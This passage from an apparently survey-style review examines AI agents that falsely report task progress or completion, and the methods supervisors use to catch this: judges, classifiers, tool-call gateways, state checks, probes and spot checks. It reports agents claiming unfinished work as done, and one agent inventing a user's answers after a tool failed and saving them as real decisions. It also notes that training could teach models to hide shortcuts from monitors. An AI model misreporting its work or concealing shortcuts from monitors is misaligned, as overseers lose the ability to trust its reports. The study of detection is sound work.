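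Of the 11 models that attempted all the telecom tasks, seven included the tag in at least 93 per cent of their messages. The other four did so in at most about 10 per cent. Among the models that usually reported, accuracy depended heavily on the stage:

| Model | Before acting | Work under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
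| GPT-6 Astra | Almost 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were accurate at the start and end of a task but nearly always wrong in the middle. In the five models that did worst in the middle, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong tags named a stage that the task had already passed. The rest marked completion too early. Outdated tags can also do harm. If an agent has issued a refund but still reports that it is only ready to act, a supervisor might cancel the task, believing that nothing has changed, or give it to another agent that issues the refund again.

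The newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had a different weakness. They tagged the stage of the work correctly 74 to 100 per cent of the time while it was under way, but only 48 to 64 per cent of the time after it was complete. All their wrong tags on completed work named an earlier stage, so a supervisor who relied on them would keep waiting for work that was already finished. These errors were more common in tasks that ended in a transfer to a human, and in messages sent before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved.

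The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the table also depend on how the supervisor's program reads the messages, because both models wrapped their tags in an extra layer of formatting. A strict program could not read any of GPT-6 Astra's tags and would have scored it at zero throughout. The table shows the results after the researchers removed the wrapping.

#### Scripted tasks

The researchers could not control when a report was due in ordinary conversations, so they wrote StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks that pause at fixed points. At four of these points the model has to report the stage, and at a fifth it should call a tool without reporting.

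Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported less reliably before completing a task than after, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. One Qwen model's reports were correct 98 per cent of the time on finished tasks, but only 1 to 3 per cent of the time when it was about to act or had just acted. The seventh model, GPT-5.5, had a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

The errors differed from those in τ²-bench. In StageIF, models more often omitted the report or called the next tool instead, and less often named the wrong stage. Most models also kept reporting after completion, when no report was due.

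#### Attempts to improve the reports

The researchers tried several remedies in StageIF:

- They told the model the true stage, so that it only had to repeat it. This did not generally close the gap.
- They asked for the same fixed word at every stage, so that the model did not have to work anything out. This did not generally close the gap either.
- They put a reminder at the end of the prompt. Models left out fewer reports but still called tools in place of reporting. The largest gain was 9.3 percentage points.
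- They switched the models' written reasoning on or off. This changed the kind of failure without removing it.

In another experiment, the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models, although the task was as incomplete as before. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

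Requiring reports can also interfere with the work. In full runs of the scripted tasks, agents whose sessions depended on progress tags completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than agents whose sessions ended when they stopped calling tools. Nearly 23 per cent of the sessions that required tags ended because a tag was missing, and under 2 per cent because the agent had claimed completion too early. The agents required to use tags also had longer instructions, so the tags may not explain the whole difference.

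### False reports in everyday use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, rather than benchmark tasks chosen by researchers. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work. For example, an agent might say that a feature worked, and the developer would reply that it still failed.

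The method can find a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the conversation. It therefore misses false reports that caused damage without being noticed and those that a developer corrected without commenting.

The share of episodes that involved misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. Agents may have improved faster at other things, such as writing correct code. Part of the rise may also reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which had a higher share of misreporting (27 per cent) than agents inside code editors (20 per cent). Within each group, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

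In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce also searched 8,600 real sessions for "overselling", in which an agent gives the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. It found severe cases in 1.8 per cent of sessions. A case counted as severe if the false report was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about the design of a product. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a specific decision for each question, saved the decisions in a file that other agents would rely on, and gave the user a summary. The user asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. It had reasonably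 inferred that the link worked because it had written the link itself and confirmed that the new version was live.

Tang and colleagues and Transluce both drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, so their findings are not fully independent. Their percentages also cannot be compared directly with each other or with the benchmarks, because each has a different denominator:

| Source | False or misleading reports | As a share of |
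|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | 80.4% | Incomplete file reviews |
| Advani, airline tasks | 45% | Failed tasks |
| Advani, AppWorld | 75.8% | Failed tasks with an explicit status, in two agent designs |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Transluce | 1.8% | Coding sessions, severe cases only |

The last row is a good starting point for a developer who wants to know how often to expect a serious false report in ordinary work. The first three rows are more useful to someone who already suspects the work is incomplete and wants to know whether the agent would admit it.

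Model developers describe the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

### Why agents misreport

A false report shows that an agent's account differs from the record of its work, but not that the agent intended to deceive anyone. Neither OverclaimBench nor Transluce requires intent when defining a false report. In the case of the broken question tool, the agent's written reasoning also treated the invented answers as the user's real choices. Someone who read that reasoning would have found the same error as in the report, and no private account that contradicted it.

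#### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts and reinforcing those that score well. If the grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work, a confident summary of half-finished work may score higher than an admission that the work is unfinished. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

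*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) supports part of this account. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This shows that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but the experiment did not measure completion reports.

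False claims could also arise without a mistaken grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did what it reported, training would not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it. The agent would claim work it had not done only later, on tasks long or tedious enough for it to stop early.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but in OverclaimBench they still gave misleading reports on 93.6 per cent of the reviews they left incomplete. The training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to long ones. Nobody can tell how much it helped without comparing GPT-5.6 with a version that lacked it.

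The newest models often report finished tasks as unfinished. Rewards for apparent success do not easily explain this, because an agent that had learned only to look successful should instead report unfinished tasks as finished.

#### Losing track of the work

An agent may sincerely report something false because it has lost track of what it did. This would fit the outdated tags in τ²-bench, where agents named stages they had already passed. It could also explain some false reports after delegation, if the main agent never learned which files its subagents had skipped.

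This explanation is weaker for the main OverclaimBench results. An agent could easily overlook three unread files out of 200, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed completeness just as often. The agents also had access to the record of their tool calls, although a model does not necessarily use everything in its context window. In the proof-review task, the researchers gave a model a single file with a faulty step. In some reports, the model restated the step in its correct form, then approved the proof. It also stated in these reports that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one in the file.

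The StageIF results are also evidence against simple forgetting as an explanation. Telling models the true stage did not generally help, and reports improved at the end of the task, when the original instruction was furthest away. This evidence applies mainly to missing reports, and less to the outdated tags in τ²-bench, because models rarely named the wrong stage in StageIF.

#### Ambiguous instructions

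An agent and its supervisor may also judge completion differently, as the squad leader and the commander did at Objective Golf. An agent that transfers a customer to a human may have done everything it can, even though the customer's problem remains unsolved. This may be why the newest models hesitated to mark such tasks as completed. The same ambiguity could have contributed to the rise in false claims when researchers assigned the last step to another system, since the agent's share of the work was then arguably over.

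Ambiguity could also explain why an agent asked to "review" a collection reads only a sample, but not why it would then say it had read every file.

Researchers often cannot tell from conversation logs which explanation is correct. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48 per cent of the episodes that involved misreporting. In an experiment, researchers could give an agent a list of the files it had not opened, just before it wrote its report. If the false claims stopped, the agent had probably lost track of its work. Researchers could also add a precise definition of "complete" to the instructions. If that stopped the false claims, the original instructions were probably at fault. To test the effect of rewards, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with a grader that read only the final report and one with a grader that also checked the record of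 the work.

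## Language-model agents since 2023: checking reports against other evidence

A supervisor can catch a false report by comparing it with other evidence, without knowing why the agent made it. The less of this evidence the agent produced, the more useful it is. The agent writes its plan and closing message entirely by itself. A transcript also includes the outputs of the tools it called, and a database shows what changed, whatever the agent reported.

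### How developers supervise agents

Many supervisors still depend heavily on the agent's reports. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did look at its actions or reasoning, they skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers noticed trouble only indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long.

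They put more effort into planning the work beforehand and reviewing it afterwards. The reviews relied on shortcuts:

| Shortcut | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | Small errors are easy to miss |
| Give two agents the same task and compare | Both may make the same mistake |

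Tests are the strongest of these because their results come from running the code. Developers also tended to trust agents in areas they did not know well, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers. Their habits also may not suit longer tasks. If an agent works alone for a day, a supervisor who checks only at the end may discover that it went wrong in the first hour.

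### A second model as judge

A supervisor with too many transcripts to read can ask another language model to judge whether each task was completed. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of 295 customer-service runs.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen run in which the agent falsely claimed success than to a randomly chosen run in which it succeeded. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1.

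The best result was 0.64, so the judge put about 36 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Advani tried giving the judges a checklist, asking them to go through the run step by step, and removing everything the agent had written. No version scored above 0.65, including one with the full task specification, which even the agent had not received.

The judges put too much trust in confident wording. Advani compared failed tasks that the agent claimed had succeeded with failed tasks where it admitted failure, and the judges usually rated the first kind as more complete. They were therefore most suspicious of the runs in which the agent had already warned the user.

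Removing the closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so its wording was only part of the problem. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, the judges saw a list of tool calls with no closing message, and the best score was 0.54. The judges tended to treat a long list as a sign of success, even when every call had only read data.

These judges were 2024 and 2025 models, so stronger models may do better. The type of task matters too. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used two other models to judge agents that could not obtain a file they needed. Those judges scored between 0.72 and 0.84, perhaps because a failed attempt to open a file is easier to recognise than a refund that never reached the database.

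### Trained classifiers

Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled examples. They learned to weight the words and word pairs in closing messages by which ones accompanied false claims. They scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in the training data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. A classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

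On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95. It learned to recognise agents that read a lot of data, changed nothing and then claimed success. But the collection contained only failed runs, so the classifier was separating false claims from admitted failures. A supervisor can already do that by reading the agent's status field. The lower customer-service score better indicates how useful a classifier would be.

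False claims made up about 7 per cent of the customer-service runs that ended either in success or in a false claim of it. At that rate, Advani's results imply the following for 1,000 completion reports, 70 of them false:

| Reports that a person reviews | False reports caught | Genuine successes reviewed | False reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most suspicious | 36 | 14 | 34 |
| The 100 most suspicious | 50 | 50 | 20 |
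| The 200 most suspicious | 62 | 138 | 8 |

A person who picked 100 reports at random would catch about seven.

The classifier was much better than the best judge at detecting false claims. According to Advani, it caught 72 per cent of them, while the judge caught only 13 per cent when it flagged a tenth of the runs. These catch rates alone exaggerate the difference, because nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false claims, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them that way. But at these catch rates the classifier also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging about 5 per cent of genuine successes, compared with about 8 per cent for the judge.

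The classifiers' main drawback is that they need labelled examples from the same setting. Those trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier's score recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The labels must come from checking what actually happened, so a supervisor has to inspect some results directly before a classifier can help with the rest.

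### Records of tool calls

The program that runs an agent's tool calls can also record them, so the record does not depend on how the agent describes its work. OverclaimBench used such a record to find out which files agents had opened.

Ordinary logs, however, can fail to show which task an action was for, a gap that *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) aims to close. Suppose a user asks an agent, at about the same time, to summarise recent sales and to prepare a board report. The log shows that the agent read two documents, searched a chat channel, posted a draft there and wrote a report. The log would look the same whether the agent read the second document for the summary or for the board report.

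Whenever a log does not record which task each action belonged to, at least two ways of assigning actions to tasks fit it equally well. An investigator can guess from the timing but cannot be sure.

Mishra and Sharad propose a *gateway*, a program that sits between the agent and its tools:

1. When someone delegates a task, the gateway issues an identifier and ties it to that person's verified identity.
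2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call the agent makes for the task.
3. If the agent passes part of the task to a subagent, the gateway creates a new identifier and links it to the original.
4. It translates each tool's operations into common terms, such as "read", "write" and "share".
5. If a call arrives without an identifier, it records the task as unknown.

A main agent often passes on its subagents' claims without checking them. The links between identifiers would help, because a supervisor could use them to list every file that any subagent had opened and compare the list with the final report.

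The record can also reveal actions that nobody asked for. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales also reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large chat channel. Each action might look normal in a separate log, but grouping them under one task shows that the agent went well beyond it.

In a small trial, the gateway added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. Mishra and Sharad also simulated three kinds of work and tried to group actions by task, using the request identifiers that many tools already record. In two of the three, this method typically found 6 per cent or less of a task's actions. They give the gateway a score of 100 per cent for the calls it handles, but its design guarantees this score because the gateway itself recorded the correct answers.

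The gateway records only actions that pass through it. If a call is missing, either the agent did not make it or the call went by another route, so a gap in the record is ambiguous in the same way as a missed message. A recorded call shows only that the agent used the tool, and the agent may have changed the wrong booking.

### Checking the final state

A supervisor needs a state check to find out whether the work had its intended effect. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the customer finds out at check-in.

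ThinkingBox is a test environment designed to catch such failures. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to test agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting support. The hotel task works as follows:

1. The program creates a fresh set of records in which the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open.
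2. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who gives the booking reference and the preference only if asked.
3. When the conversation ends, the program retrieves the records through a connection that the agent cannot use.
4. It compares them with the correct result, in which the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved. A missing, wrong or extra change means that the agent fails.

The agent can make its tool calls in any order as long as the final records are correct. In 30 of the tasks, the test also checks the final message, for example whether the agent told the customer that a quiet room was subject to availability. A second model answers these narrow questions because no database field contains the answers. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for business software, compares snapshots from before and after each run, which can also expose unintended changes.

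Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their main problem. The shares below are averages across 14 models:

| Main problem | Share of failures | Would a record of tool calls reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% | Usually, because the error is in the record |
| The tool made a change, but the final state was wrong | 10.3% | Only to someone who knew what the change should have been |
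| The agent gave an incomplete or contradictory answer | 7.0% | No, because the problem is in the conversation |
| The agent never attempted the required change | 2.9% | Yes, if the supervisor knew which change to expect |

A supervisor who reads the tool errors would therefore see a warning of most failures, but would need a state check to detect those in the second row. That kind of failure has become rare in the newest models. It occurred in about 22 per cent of all runs by o3-pro, but in less than 1 per cent of runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These figures include failed runs in which the agent did not claim success.

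Repeated state checks can also show which tasks an agent completes reliably. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 per cent of its attempts overall, and it passed all 20 attempts on 47.5 per cent of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed all 20 on only about 0.03 per cent of tasks. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks that it always or nearly always completed, and a supervisor could check those less often. Kimi K3 was less predictable, passing 57.4 per cent of its attempts overall but all 20 attempts on only 17.6 per cent of tasks.

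### Results that are expensive to check

ThinkingBox can check the final state because its designers specified the correct one in advance. In ordinary work the supervisor has to specify it, which may take as much effort as doing the task. If an agent reports that it found no errors in 240 proofs, the obvious way to check is to review the proofs again. Other results, such as the design of a logo, depend on taste.

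Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a supervisor delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and otherwise divides it until each part can be verified that way. For example, instead of asking for a general security review, a developer could ask for a list of every place where a program accepts outside data and a test of each one. Another program could compare the list with the code, and the developer could run the tests. The parts may still leave something out, such as a weakness that arises only when two of them interact.

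If the supervisor cannot inspect the result, Tomašev and colleagues suggest three other ways to verify it:

- An independent auditor, human or machine, examines the work. The supervisor then has to trust the auditor.
- Several agents judge the result, and those in the majority receive a reward. They may still share the same mistake.
- The executor supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program on given data. This does not show that the program was the right one for the task.

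These are proposals, and the framework includes no experiments on how well they work.

A supervisor could also plant a known defect in the material, as in OverclaimBench. If the agent does not report the defect, the supervisor has good reason to doubt the review. Finding the defect is weaker evidence that the review was complete, because agents in OverclaimBench that falsely claimed a complete review still found about 42 per cent of the planted defects.

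### Checking and the low rate in telecom

Independent checks might also prevent false reports. Advani tentatively suggests that this explains the low rate of false success on telecom tasks, where customers could check their own phones.

The AppWorld results are consistent with this explanation. False claims made up 65 per cent of failures in the shopping app and 94.5 per cent in the music app. Advani points out that shopping tasks require definite actions, such as placing an order, which makes failure harder to hide.

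But the telecom tasks also differed from the others in subject, tools and instructions. Being able to check also didn't prevent the error in the simulated telecom task where the agent called "done" while the connection was still slow. Researchers could test the explanation by running the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the phone and once with one who cannot.

### Reading the model's internal state

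Early robot controllers had direct access to their own variables. A supervisor can get similar access if it can read the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. MCAIR, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses these numbers to estimate the risk of a false completion report.

In one experiment, three small open-weight models attempted tasks such as reading a file or downloading a document. In some tasks the tools worked, and in others the required file was unavailable. People labelled each report on the impossible tasks as honest or false. Of the 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in a false report.

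At each step, MCAIR records the numbers from one of the model's middle or later layers. It combines those from the first step, the last step and the two or three steps before the last, then passes them to a simple classifier called a *probe*. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the same measure as the judges. The judges' best scores for the three models were between 0.83 and 0.84.

The probe also works while the agent is still running. In runs that ended in a false report, the estimated risk was usually already higher before the agent wrote it. If the risk passes 50 per cent, MCAIR asks the agent to review what it has done, including whether it failed to open a file and whether it used a substitute that it should disclose. It checks the final report in the same way. This greatly reduced false reports:

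| Model | Instruction to the agent | False reports without MCAIR | False reports with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Do not give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Report any limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Do not give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Report any limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

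Asking the agent to report its limitations requires no access to the model and helped considerably even without the probe. With both measures, 10 to 14 per cent of reports were still false. Even when the correction makes a report more honest, the agent still does not have the missing file.

Every false report came from an impossible task, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise impossible tasks. That would still be useful, but it is easier than telling a false report from an honest one about the same failure. Xu and colleagues also did not test the method on a large proprietary model. Customers who use such a model over the internet usually cannot read its internal numbers, so only the developer could run the probe.

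### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a supervisor who reads it may learn things that the final report omits. For example, an agent may write that it could not open a file and will guess the contents.

However, the model also writes this reasoning text, so it is partly another account by the executor. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its actions was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but that the agent still sounded confident. The reasoning can also contain the same error as the report. In one case, an agent invented answers and treated them as the user's own in both.

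Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state, so a supervisor who finds no mention of a problem in that reasoning cannot conclude that there was none.

Training could make the reasoning even less informative. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. A supervisor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning could not tell which had happened.

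The same question arises for probes. Xu and colleagues did not train their agents to lower the probe's risk score, so their results do not show whether the probe would stay accurate if a developer did.

### Monitoring options

A supervisor can combine several of these methods. Tomašev and colleagues organise the options into five choices, each with a lighter and a more intensive version:

| Choice | Lighter | More intensive |
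|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | The result | The steps, methods and resources used along the way |
| Where to get evidence | Changes in shared files, databases or code | Status requests to the agent, or regular updates from it |
| Access to the agent | Inputs and outputs only | Its reasoning, memory and decision logic |
| Privacy | The agent reveals its data and unfinished work | The agent proves that its work is correct without revealing the data |
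| Subagents | Monitor only the agent that received the task | Also require signed statements about its subagents |

More intensive monitoring does not always provide stronger evidence. Status updates can be more detailed than changes in a shared database, but unlike those changes, they depend on the agent's honesty. An agent's signed statement about its subagent shows who made it and that nobody has altered it, but it can still be false. The supervisor is relying on the agent's ability to monitor its subagent, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how the agent does this.

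They recommend closer monitoring for tasks that are critical or hard to undo. They also warn against asking people to approve too many steps, because people who receive constant requests may start approving them without looking.

### Spot checks

A supervisor who cannot check every report can check a random sample. If a share p of completion reports is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

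1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10 per cent are false, 29 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ is about 0.95. Rarer false reports require many more checks:

| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are correct only if checking a false report always reveals that it is false. If checking reveals only 80 per cent of the false reports examined, the supervisor needs 36 checks instead of 29 when a tenth of the reports are false.

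The sample has to be random, because if the supervisor checks only the tasks that are easiest to verify, the result applies only to those tasks. A sample with no false reports also doesn't prove that every report is true. After 29 checks without a false report, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the share of false reports is below about 10 per cent, but it could still be 5 per cent.

Spot checks are better at revealing a problem than at removing it. If 100 of 1,000 reports are false, 29 random checks will find about three of them and leave the other 97 in place. To catch more, the supervisor can check the reports that a classifier rates most suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest. The random checks show how many false reports the classifier misses and supply new labelled examples from the same setting.

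The best number of checks depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a company receives the 1,000 reports from the classifier example, 70 of them false. A check costs £5 and always gives the right answer, and an undetected false report costs £100:

| Reports checked | Cost of checks | Cost of undetected false reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| The 100 most suspicious | £500 | £2,000 | £2,500 |
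| The 200 most suspicious | £1,000 | £800 | £1,800 |
| All 1,000 | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |

Checking the 200 most suspicious reports is the cheapest of these options. If each undetected false report cost £10,000 instead, the eight that this option misses would cost £80,000, and the company should check every report.
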